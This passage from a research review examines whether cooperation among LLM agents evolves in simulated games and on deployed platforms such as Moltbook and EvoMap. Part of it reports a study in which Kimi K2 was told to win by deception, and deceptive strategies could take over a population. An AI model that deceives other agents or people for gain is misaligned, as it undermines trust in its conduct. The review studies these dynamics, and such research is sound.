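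The study prints the most typical program of each kind, and two of them show how reactions change the result. GPT-5.4 Mini's typical Collective program contributes in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least half of the group contributed in the round before. Its typical Selfish program withholds at first, contributes once at least half of the others have done so for two rounds running, and withholds again in the last round. Following both programs through 20 rounds in a group of 4 gives these earnings:

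| Collective users in the group | Each Collective user earns | Each Selfish user earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 37 | 40 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 40 | – |

Selfish users earn more than Collective users in every mixed group. But a second Collective user nearly doubles everyone's earnings, and Collective users are more likely to be in a group that has two. In an evenly split population, Collective users earn 35.8 on average and Selfish users earn 30.4. Once more than about 80% of users are Collective, most groups would have two Collective users whatever any one user chose. Selfish users then earn more on average, so neither attitude can drive out the other.

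With the same programs, a group of 64 needs 32 Collective users to sustain contributions. If the population is evenly split between Collective and Selfish users, one user's attitude decides whether a group reaches its threshold in about 10% of cases, compared with 37.5% in groups of 4. At this even split, Collective users in groups of 64 earn slightly less than Selfish ones.

Two other results support this account. In mixtures of a single model's Collective and Selfish programs, welfare in the public goods game collapsed for Claude and GPT at around 40% Collective, as would happen if many programs stopped contributing below some threshold. When each user played 16 games per generation instead of 4, efficiency in groups of 4 barely changed, from 65% to 63%. Luck matters less over 16 games, so the small change indicates that cooperation doesn't depend on a few users who happened to land in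 good groups.

Contributors also get back less in a large group (0.03 units) than in a small one (0.5 units), which may explain some of the fall from 65% to 4%.

### Long games between two players

A free-rider is easiest to punish in a two-player game. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had language models write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then simulated the strategies' evolution. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from three companies. Each model wrote 25 programs for each of three attitudes (Aggressive, Cooperative and Neutral) in each of three prompt styles. Pairs of programs played 1,000 rounds with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A well-mixed population of 12 then evolved under the Moran process until all its members had the same attitude.

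With equal numbers of each attitude at the start and no errors in play, Cooperative was the most frequent winner for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style. Neutral was slightly ahead in the other two. Averaged over all twelve, the share of runs in which Aggressive took over was:

| Aggressive agents at the start | Expected if payoffs had no effect | Without errors | With 10% of moves reversed at random |
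|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 42% | 65% |

Without errors, selection clearly worked against aggression. With errors, the results were close to what chance alone would produce. Programs that retaliate also retaliate against accidents, which makes cooperation less profitable. These results are averages, and the models differed widely. With errors and an Aggressive majority at the start, the share of runs that Aggressive won ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

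Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict with the bad outcomes among hundreds of agents and leaves open whether the copying rule or the population size explains it. The number of players in each game is a more plausible explanation, because *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* kept the copying rule and the population of 512 the same, and cooperation still depended on whether groups had 4 or 64 members.

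Both studies used GPT-5.4 Mini, whose uncooperative programs did poorly in pairs but mostly well in groups of 64. In pairs, its Aggressive programs almost never cooperated when written with one of the prompt styles. These programs earned about 1.1 per round against Cooperative programs, which earned 3 against one another. They won only 2% of runs when the attitudes started in equal proportions and there were no errors. In groups of 64, where players can't single out a free-rider, GPT's Selfish programs also cooperated little, but they took over most of the population in the public goods and threshold games. Claude's Selfish programs were more common in the resource game. The two studies worded their instructions differently, so the comparison isn't exact.

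Cooperation isn't certain even if players can read each other's programs before they play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave the model Kimi K2 one of three goals: to earn as much as possible, to do so without exploiting the opponent, or to do so by deception where that helped. They measured each type's average earnings against the others and entered them in the replicator equation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and harm each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, the plain payoff-maximisers always took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative strategies are harder to program there because simple reciprocity isn't enough.

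### Five models that hardly respond to risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) let the models choose every move themselves, then calculated which model users would end up with. In their game, six players try to prevent a shared disaster. Each starts with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, the players see all earlier contributions and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p.

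If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) units on average. The target is therefore worth reaching only when p is above one half, and when p is 0, every contribution is wasted.

Six copies of the same model played together at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1, with ten games at each level:

| Model | Average contribution at p = 0 | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
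|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

All the models except Grok contributed about a fair share at every positive level of risk p. Their average contributions for p below ½ and p above ½ differed by at most 0.2 units. GPT's contributions differed between no risk and some risk, but hardly changed as the risk rose further. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1.

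Grok's groups kept contributing long after they had reached the target. Qwen's groups contributed steadily for nine rounds, but almost every player gave nothing in the last round, so the groups missed a target they would have reached if players had repeated their previous move.

Huynh and colleagues found that removing hints about an equal split from the prompt didn't lower contributions, and that most models still contributed at zero risk when the wording was neutral. When the prompt added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk dropped to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, though Grok's stayed at 36.7. Even with that addition, only GPT went from contributing little at low risk (7.7 units at p = 0.1) to contributing a fair share at high risk (20.1 at p = 0.9). When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified correctly whether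 contributing or keeping the money paid more at a given risk, but their contributions didn't follow their answers.

The models responded more to other players than to risk. When one model played with five scripted partners who always contributed the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what the model gave, for every model except Grok. Risk explained at most 5%. But the models seldom chose the most profitable response. They played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the optimal play was to give a fair share. With partners who never contributed, Qwen and Grok each gave more than 11 units after the target had become unreachable.

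### When the whole population sits at one table

Huynh and colleagues also tested every pair of models together, in every proportion, and used the payoffs to calculate which model would prevail if users copied one another by the Fermi rule. Copying depended far more on payoff here than among the 512 users. A lead of two units out of 40 gave an 88% chance of being copied.

In a population of six, all playing at one table, Qwen did best. It contributed less than its tablemates, and whoever contributes least at a table always earns most there, whether or not the group succeeds. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target in 47% of games when selection determined the models, compared with 76% when the models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random tables, Gemini, which almost always contributed an exact fair share, did best at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. At p = 0.1, Qwen did best in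 both populations.

A simplified example shows why population size matters. Let p be 0.9, and suppose five Gemini users contribute 20 units each while one Qwen user skips the last round and contributes 18. The pool totals only 118 units. Given the likely catastrophe, the expected payoff is 2 units for each Gemini user and 2.2 for the Qwen user. If these six are the whole population, Qwen looks like the better choice, and no one can see what a group without a Qwen user would earn.

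If a seventh user joins, also with Gemini, and the tables are drawn at random, each Gemini user plays without Qwen one time in six. Gemini users earn 20 units in those games, which raises their average to 5, while the Qwen user still earns 2.2. With 30 users, only one of them with Qwen, the Gemini average is 16.9. The example exaggerates the damage from the Qwen agent, since tables of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in 11 of 30 games. But it agrees with the full calculation, in which the advantage passed to Gemini at seven or eight users.

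Pairwise comparison hurts cooperators on a ring because it compares agents who play together. Users who compare themselves with people from other groups can also see the benefits of cooperation.

A larger population can therefore help cooperation even though larger groups harm it. Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept groups at six players, while the simulation with 512 users enlarged the groups and kept the population fixed. However, Gemini's success is less secure than Qwen's low contributions might suggest, because the winner changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the competing models.

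Researchers can also make whole groups compete. Huynh and colleagues describe one such study, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and others. Prompts that evolved under individual selection ended up defecting, while selection between groups kept them prosocial. This fits the example of the single table, where a prompt that exploits its own group does well when agents are compared within the group but badly when groups are compared with each other.

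### Passing strategies on to the next generation

Users may also rewrite a successful prompt instead of copying it exactly. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, using 12 agents that all ran the same model. In each round, a donor could give some of its resources to a partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. A donor saw what its partner had last given to another agent, and a little of what that other agent had given before. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

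Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on average became richer over the generations, which in this game means they gave more. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents gave less over time. For Claude, the outcome also seemed to depend on how much agents gave at first. In the three runs where cooperation succeeded, agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two where it failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

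These models are from 2024, and their ranking doesn't carry over to newer ones. GPT-4o came last here, but in a different game, GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models Zúñiga Bolívar tested.

The Claude agents may have become more generous for a reason other than selection. In the best run, new agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read. If Claude tends to make any strategy more generous when it rewrites it, giving would increase even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility but do not test it.

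*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included the missing control in a different experiment. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds, and only their prompts differed. An agent earned 100 currency units per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost it 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (piece of text) it produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents to create a replacement. Nobody told the agents about the payments.

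The control had no money. Each round, the experiment replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents. This is blind copying with mutation, so any trend in the control comes from chance or from how the model rewrites prompts.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
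| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the control, about half as much as in the market that punished mistakes. With only ten runs, the rise in the control wasn't statistically significant, but it is large enough that an experiment without a control could easily overstate the effect of selection. The evidence is clearer for the market that charged for tokens, because accuracy fell there but tended to rise without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues compared the final rounds and attribute three of the four market changes to selection, all except the longer answers in the market that punished mistakes.

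Accuracy collapsed in the token market because agents that showed less of their working used fewer tokens and made more mistakes, even though the market did not reward wrong answers. In eight of the ten runs in this market, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

The agents in this experiment didn't play a game with one another, so it provides no direct evidence about cooperation. But its control could answer the question about Claude's generosity. The simulation with 512 users avoids the problem in another way, because its users draw their programs from a fixed set that no model rewrites between generations.

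### Copying success or agreeing on a rule

Agents that see how well others are doing can also decide for themselves whether to follow them. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested this with agents that shared a fishery-like resource and had to work out the payoffs from experience. Each agent learned what a few others had done and earned. The group also voted every round on a common rule for harvesting. Gupta and colleagues then removed these features one at a time and measured how many rounds passed before the resource ran out or an agent starved, up to a limit of 50:

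| What agents had | Average survival, in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 16.2 |
| Information about successful peers only | 17.6 |
| Voting on a rule only | 27.1 |

When agents started with selfish instructions, groups that only voted lasted 38.2 rounds on average, and seeing who was successful added little more than one round. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents followed peers who were doing well in the short term and might simply have been taking too much. Information about peers was more useful when agents started out altruistic. The result for selfish agents agrees with the outcome in groups of 64, where copying high earners also left the group worse off.

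### Deployers who go by their own results

Companies may keep their results private, leaving a deployer with nobody to copy. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) studied deployers who choose one of ten open-weight models each round and learn only from their own payoffs and costs. This is own-payoff choice applied to models instead of actions.

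Over 300 rounds against unknown but fixed opponents, Thompson sampling had a higher combined score for payoff and cost than the three alternatives in all five games. In this method, the deployer keeps a range of plausible payoffs for each model, draws one value at random from every range and uses the model with the highest draw. As results come in, the ranges narrow, and the deployer tries poor models less and less. The alternative that did worst prompted a language model to reflect on past results and choose a model.

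Experimenting still lowered a deployer's score substantially. In the Cournot game, where two firms decide how much to produce, Thompson sampling scored 47.7 out of 100. A deployer who knew each opponent and the best model to use against it would have scored 80.7. Staying with the best single model would also have beaten Thompson sampling. Copying can spare a deployer these losses, because others have already tried the models.

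The Cournot game has a conflict similar to that of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which was not among the five games. Both firms profit if both hold back, but each can gain by producing more. Llama models tended to compete aggressively, while most Granite and Mistral models held back. Scored on payoff alone, Llama 3.3 70B got 48.9 and Granite 4.1 8B only 7.8, so deployers could shift towards aggressive models without looking at one another.

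The design made restraint especially unrewarding because a model saw only the current round and couldn't punish an opponent for earlier moves. In a Prisoner's Dilemma under these conditions, a deployer who learned well would end up with a model that always defects, as an agent that plays a best response does.

### Adding a network

Unlike the well-mixed designs, *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* placed 50 GPT-4o agents on networks of several shapes and had them play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, and these prompts reproduced and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

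The low cooperation in groups of 64 doesn't contradict the theory of network reciprocity, which requires lasting neighbours, because those users met new partners in every game and could copy anyone in the population. Letting users copy prompts only from their friends would not be enough to produce network reciprocity. If their agents still dealt with strangers, the benefits of cooperation within a cluster of users would go to people outside it.

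## What has been observed among deployed AI agents

In a simulation, researchers set the payoffs and decide who can copy whom. Deployed agents have thousands of owners who make their own choices, and outsiders can only record what the agents do in public. The best-documented case is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and that Meta bought in March (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*). Agents write posts, comment, vote and form communities around topics, while the forum's rules allow humans only to watch.

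*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by 6 October. These agents wrote 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. Moltbook reported over 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz traced those registrations to about 17,000 people.

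The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works in the background on a user's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents take part in Moltbook. The user installs a text file that instructs the agent to download a checklist from Moltbook at regular intervals and carry it out. The agent reads the feed and may comment or post. A separate file on the user's computer describes the agent's personality. Most agents also have a main job, such as personal assistant or programmer, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

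### Interaction without influence

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents hardly affect one another. They used posts up to 8 February and left out any that appeared more than 1,000 times. To compare posts, they converted each one into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then ran three tests:

- **Drift.** They compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts. The differences were modest, especially for very active agents, and agents did not move towards the forum's average.
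- **Feedback.** From ten consecutive posts by an agent, they picked the 30% with the best scores and the 30% with the worst. The agent's next ten posts moved no closer to the successful ones than they did when the researchers shuffled the scores.
- **Contact.** When an agent commented on a post, they compared the 20 posts it had written before with the 20 it wrote afterwards. Its writing became no more similar to that post than to a random post from the same day.

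### More posts after upvotes

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents until the end of February and concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of posts that came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma (a running total of approval) and fell to about 35% for agents with a karma of 5.

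Part of that gap may come from the measure itself. If votes had no effect and any of an agent's n posts were equally likely to be its most popular, the average share of posts coming after the most popular one would be (n − 1)/2n. That is 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten, so agents that post little get a low share automatically. The formula always gives a share below 50%, so the 60% needs another explanation, but it doesn't have to be reward. Short commands for creating a crypto token made up 57% of all posts in the data, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. An agent that wrote one popular post and later began posting these commands would seem to have posted more because of its success.

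The same wave could explain the second result, since token commands resemble nobody's persona. Among 9,214 agents with a written persona, the average similarity between posts and persona fell from 0.345 before the most popular post to 0.256 after it. Feng and colleagues also found that agents moved away from their personas during their first week regardless of votes, so a decline after any chosen date would not be surprising. The posts had little to do with the personas in any case, since only 5.8% matched their author's persona better than 95% of random pairings did, and 5% would do so by chance.

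Feng and colleagues looked for local norms by grouping similar posts in 189 communities and asking a language model whether each group followed a clear pattern. At least one group did in 130 communities, but this doesn't show that agents learned the patterns from one another. Of 886 posts discussing the token commands, 305 were complaints, some from communities the commands had never reached. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities with at least ten posts covered nearly every topic, so a shared pattern doesn't necessarily make a community distinctive.

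### How both findings could hold

Reward may change how much agents post without changing what they write. The decline in similarity to personas is a change in content, but an agent can abandon its persona without imitating its own popular posts. The periods also differ, because Li, Li and Zhou's data stop the day before the surge in token commands.

Many agents may never have seen their feedback. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for looking at replies to one's own posts. Agents that didn't check how their posts had done could not learn from the result. But their owners could, and an owner whose agent has just had a popular post may well tell it to write more.

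Communities can also develop a common style without anyone adapting. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 42 communities over 100 days. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and significantly more varied in eight. Agents that stayed active for at least ten weeks did not grow more alike. But newcomers' first posts were already more similar to those in the community they joined (0.47 on average) than to those in another chosen at random (0.34). Agents with typical posts also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

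Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities attract and keep agents that already fit. But an agent may read a community's posts just before writing its first one, so copying could make it look as if the agent already fit when it arrived.

Some influence may last only as long as a conversation, so an average over 20 later posts would miss it. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% of comments on other posts. A divisive topic could produce the same difference without contagion, and *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that replies show association, not cause. Many comments barely respond to the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 65% of the replies they analysed as neither supporting, disputing nor rephrasing the message they answered.

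### How much is the agents' own behaviour?

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person's prompts come at irregular times. Ning Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts by their mean. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Ning Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as influenced by humans. The rest were unclear.

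These figures probably understate how many agents were autonomous, because a regular schedule doesn't always produce regular posts. An agent that checks the forum every half hour and posts with probability p each time has a score of √(1 − p). If it posts at one check in ten, it scores 0.95, and it scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-term accounts, many of which acted several times a minute and were plainly automated.

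To validate the test, Ning Li used a 44-hour shutdown after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 88% had irregular timing, as expected if people were running them. But the shutdown can make an agent look irregular. For example, an agent that posts every four hours, with ten posts on each side of a 48-hour gap, scores about 1.6 if the calculation includes the gap. Ning Li also gives conflicting accounts of the restart, writing in one passage that regular agents had to wait for their owners and in another that regular agents returned first because they didn't need their owners.

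The test also provides much of the evidence that humans started Moltbook's most famous episodes, including a mock religion about crustaceans and posts claiming consciousness. Ning Li attributes four of six such episodes to people, three because the first account to raise the topic posted irregularly and one because the topic faded after the restart.

The evidence of mass automation by a few operators is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Ning Li's data, almost all on one day. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Counting owners is harder. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents were linked to only one, and concluded that each agent had its own human. But 71% of those X accounts had no profile picture or description, so one person could have created many of them.

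For these reasons, there is no reliable estimate of how much Moltbook activity is the agents' own. This makes a null result easier to interpret than a positive one. If owners sometimes steer their agents in response to what others post, the agents should appear to influence one another, yet Li, Li and Zhou found almost no sign of influence. Increased posting after upvotes, a positive result, could come from either the agent or its owner.

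### Votes and neighbours

Nobody has observed a Prisoner's Dilemma on Moltbook. A voter gives up nothing by upvoting, and the forum has no action that corresponds to defecting against a cooperator. Upvotes are also not payoffs. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and that a post's upvotes were almost uncorrelated with its length (0.06) but somewhat correlated with its number of comments (0.32). *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) also found that posts with more comments tend to get more upvotes. An agent that imitated the most upvoted posts would therefore be following what gets attention, which is closer to conformity than to success-based copying.

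A post's upvotes also grow more slowly than its comments. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a post with ten times as many comments has about six times as many upvotes. On Reddit, the two grow roughly in proportion.

Moltbook also lacks the lasting neighbours that network reciprocity requires. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 1% of commenting relationships in the first 12 days went both ways. The median account was active for two and a half minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues put reciprocity at 3.3% over 40 days, far below the 22% to 60% they cite for human platforms. According to Ning Li, 86% of first contacts happened when an agent commented on a new post with few votes. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a study in which nearly all active agents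 were connected within a day.

This is closer to a well-mixed population than to a fixed grid. If agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with whichever agents they met in the feed, the models would give little reason to expect clusters of cooperators to survive. The data cannot be used to estimate q, the probability of blind copying, because that would require knowing which action an agent saw, what the action had earned and what the agent did next.

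### Shared instructions

Moltbook's agents all download their checklist from the same place, so one edit can change many agents at once. No agent has to observe another, and nobody compares payoffs. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to compare behaviour before and after six changes. They conclude that strict limits and explicit steps work, while general advice does not. Their own figures suggest other causes for three of the largest effects:

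| Change in 2026 | Reported effect | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February: new agents limited to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day | actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 | comments fell to about 0.4 per agent, far below the limit |
| 14 February: no crypto promotion in the main community | crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day | other posts there fell by about 79% |
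| About 1 March: no posting just because time has passed | posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day | there had been only 12,176 a day before 25 February |

A limit of 20 comments cannot by itself reduce the average to 0.4. The token craze began at the same time and probably brought in many accounts that only posted commands. In the main community, crypto posts fell by 83%, only slightly more than other posts. The drop in March followed a surge a few days earlier. A new instruction for agents to upvote what they enjoyed raised the share of comments with upvotes only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

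The instructions may have had a stronger effect on where agents post. Every example in the archived files used the community called "general", which received 63% of all posts. Almost two-thirds of those were token commands, so spam accounts for much of the concentration.

### Shared strategies and tools

EvoMap comes closer to the copying in the models. It is a network through which agents publish instructions for solving tasks and reuse one another's. An agent without suitable instructions of its own can search a central library. In *Behind EvoMap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected data on about 1.6 million items and 128,054 agents between 11 February and 30 March, and found that no other agent had ever used 98% of the items. The rest were popular, and those with similar alternatives averaged 648 downloads each.

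EvoMap ranks items by a score meant to reflect quality. In the published formula, 35% of the score comes from information supplied by the item's creator, such as its claimed success rate. Use by others counts for 30%, votes for 20% and freshness for 15%. An item needs only 25 points out of 100 to become visible to other agents, and perfect claims alone earn it 35. Ye and colleagues found that the creator's claims dominate the ranking in practice, and that more than 84% of approved items had passed tests that checked nothing, such as printing a line of text.

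Agents on EvoMap may therefore be copying items based on claimed rather than actual success. If the claims were unrelated to actual results, payoffs would not affect what spread, even though agents chose the highest-ranked items. Ye and colleagues did not measure how well the items worked, so the strength of that relationship is unknown. Early publication also seems to help an item get used. Among items with similar alternatives, 93% of those that agents used were older than at least 90% of the alternatives, although older items had also had more time to attract users.

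Strategies can spread between different models. *LongWoF-Bench* (2026) describes how instructions derived from a run by Claude Opus can be passed to Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax M3. In the simulation with 512 users, by contrast, users copied a peer's model and attitude but not the program that model had written. On EvoMap, a strategy can spread while each user keeps the same model.

Agents also recommend tools to one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 48% of the links on Moltbook led to ClawHub, a library of OpenClaw skills. Most links on the forum appeared in comments, in a pattern that suggests automated spam. Link counts don't show how many agents installed a skill or whether they chose skills that had worked well for others.

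### Copied posts, personas and models

Agents can copy what they read, and Moltbook contains a lot of repetition. Feng and colleagues found that 30% of post titles appeared at least three times. The token commands spread faster than anything else in their data and made up 96% of posts on 9 February. These figures don't show who copied whom, or whether the agents copied one another at all. Their owners may have given them the same instructions, or the same underlying model may have produced similar text independently.

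Owners can copy a personality file or switch models. Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of such changes by running 13 agents on Moltbook for a week. With the model fixed, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words depending on the personality file. With the default personality, it ranged from 92 to 216 words depending on the model. The number of communities an agent visited also varied by model, from one to eight.

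Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file matters most. But they deliberately chose different personalities, including one that told the agent to speak rarely, and ran only one agent for each setting. Their experiment shows that adopting someone else's file or model can change an agent considerably. It doesn't measure how often owners do this, or whether they choose the setups that have earned other people the most.

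## Where the comparison between AI agents and evolving populations fails

An owner who copies another agent's personality file may still get an agent that behaves differently, because the same file can have different effects on different models. In the network models this can't happen. An agent there copies an action, or a probability of cooperating, and then behaves exactly like the agent it copied. Most of the models share five assumptions of this kind:

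- Payoffs stay the same, and differences in payoff drive change.
- What an agent copies determines how it behaves.
- Chance affects each agent separately.
- Agents copy their neighbours, so behaviour spreads locally.
- Agents play long enough between revisions for their earnings to reflect how they play.

People don't fully meet these assumptions either, but AI agents can break them in ways that people can't.

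### Payoffs and instructions

In the models, the payoff table alone determines which action is best for an agent. An LLM agent receives the table as part of a prompt, and its choice also depends on the rest of the prompt and on its training. A single sentence in the prompt can affect the choice more than the payoffs do, as happened when Huynh and colleagues told Claude that only its own cash payoff mattered.

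In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all four payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so an agent that cared only about payoffs would play the same way at every scale. Five models each played ten-round games against copies of themselves in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise, and included a line saying that each agent was either cooperative or selfish.

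| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales | Effect of the cooperative persona, factor 0.1 or less | Effect of the cooperative persona, factor 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37%, 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44%, 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68%, 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40%, 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, 91% | −44 | −30 |

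The persona columns compare agents told they were cooperative with agents told they were selfish. Qwen and Grok cooperated less under the cooperative persona at every payoff scale, and all five models did so at the smallest. In an interrogation, "cooperative" could also mean helpful to the police, but the data don't show why the instruction had the opposite effect.

Average cooperation across the five models rose with the stakes. Most of the rise came from GPT and Grok, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative. The largest changes occurred at or below the normal scale. Above it, the models showed no common pattern, so the result may reflect how models handle fractions more than how they respond to high stakes.

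Han and colleagues compared this with a population of 100 that copies by the Fermi rule, choosing among four fixed strategies. The rule depends only on the payoff gap multiplied by the selection strength β, so multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. As the stakes rose, always defecting took over almost completely. When the payoffs were multiplied by 0.25 or more, it made up 45% to 100% of the evolving population, whereas only 26% to 31% of the language models' games resembled it.

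The two results move in opposite directions but are compatible, because one describes how fixed agents play and the other describes which strategies survive when agents copy success. In a deployment, higher stakes could make agents cooperate more while also making their users quicker to copy whoever defects profitably. With β at 0.1, a user has a 55% chance of copying a peer who earned 2 units more. If all payoffs are ten times larger, the chance is 88%.

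### Copies that differ from the original

The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, separates the effect of who gets copied from the effect of changes made during copying. In the notation of *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025), it reads

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is an agent's cooperation rate, w is the number of copies it leaves relative to the average, and Δz is the difference between its copies' cooperation rate and its own. The covariance is the selection term, which is negative when agents that cooperate more leave fewer copies. The second term, the transmission term, is the average change during copying, weighted by the number of copies. In the network models it is zero unless agents make random errors.

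Suppose that half of all agents cooperate 75% of the time and the other half 25%, so the average is 50%. The less cooperative agents earn more, and users make an average of 1.2 copies of each of them, compared with 0.8 of each of the others. If the copies were exact, 40% of the next generation would cooperate 75% of the time and 60% would cooperate 25% of the time. The average would fall to 45%, so the selection term is −5 points.

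Now suppose that a language model rewrites every prompt that users copy, and that its version always makes the agent cooperate 8 percentage points more often. The two groups then cooperate 83% and 33% of the time, and the average is 53%. Cooperation has risen by 3 points even though the defectors earned more. An observer who saw only the rise might wrongly conclude that cooperators had earned more. If the model rewrote only half of the copies, the transmission term would be 4 points and cooperation would fall by 1 point.

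These numbers are invented, but the question they illustrate is open in Vallinder and Hughes' experiment, where new agents modified the advice of the richest survivors. In the best run of each model, the share of resources that agents gave away rose by an average of 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run and in two of the GPT-4o run. From this we can tell the direction of the selection term in those generations, but not how much of the trend came from rewriting. Pilgrim and colleagues' control without selection measures the effect of rewriting directly. Subtracting that effect from the change in a market gives only a rough estimate of selection, because the effect of rewriting may depend on which prompts have survived.

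The same prompt can produce different behaviour when copied to another model. In Han and colleagues' games with a factor of 0.25 or more, telling Claude that it was selfish instead of cooperative lowered its cooperation by 21 points, while the same change raised Qwen's by 68. A Qwen user who copied the selfish prompt from a successful Claude user would therefore get more cooperation, even though the prompt had made Claude cooperate less.

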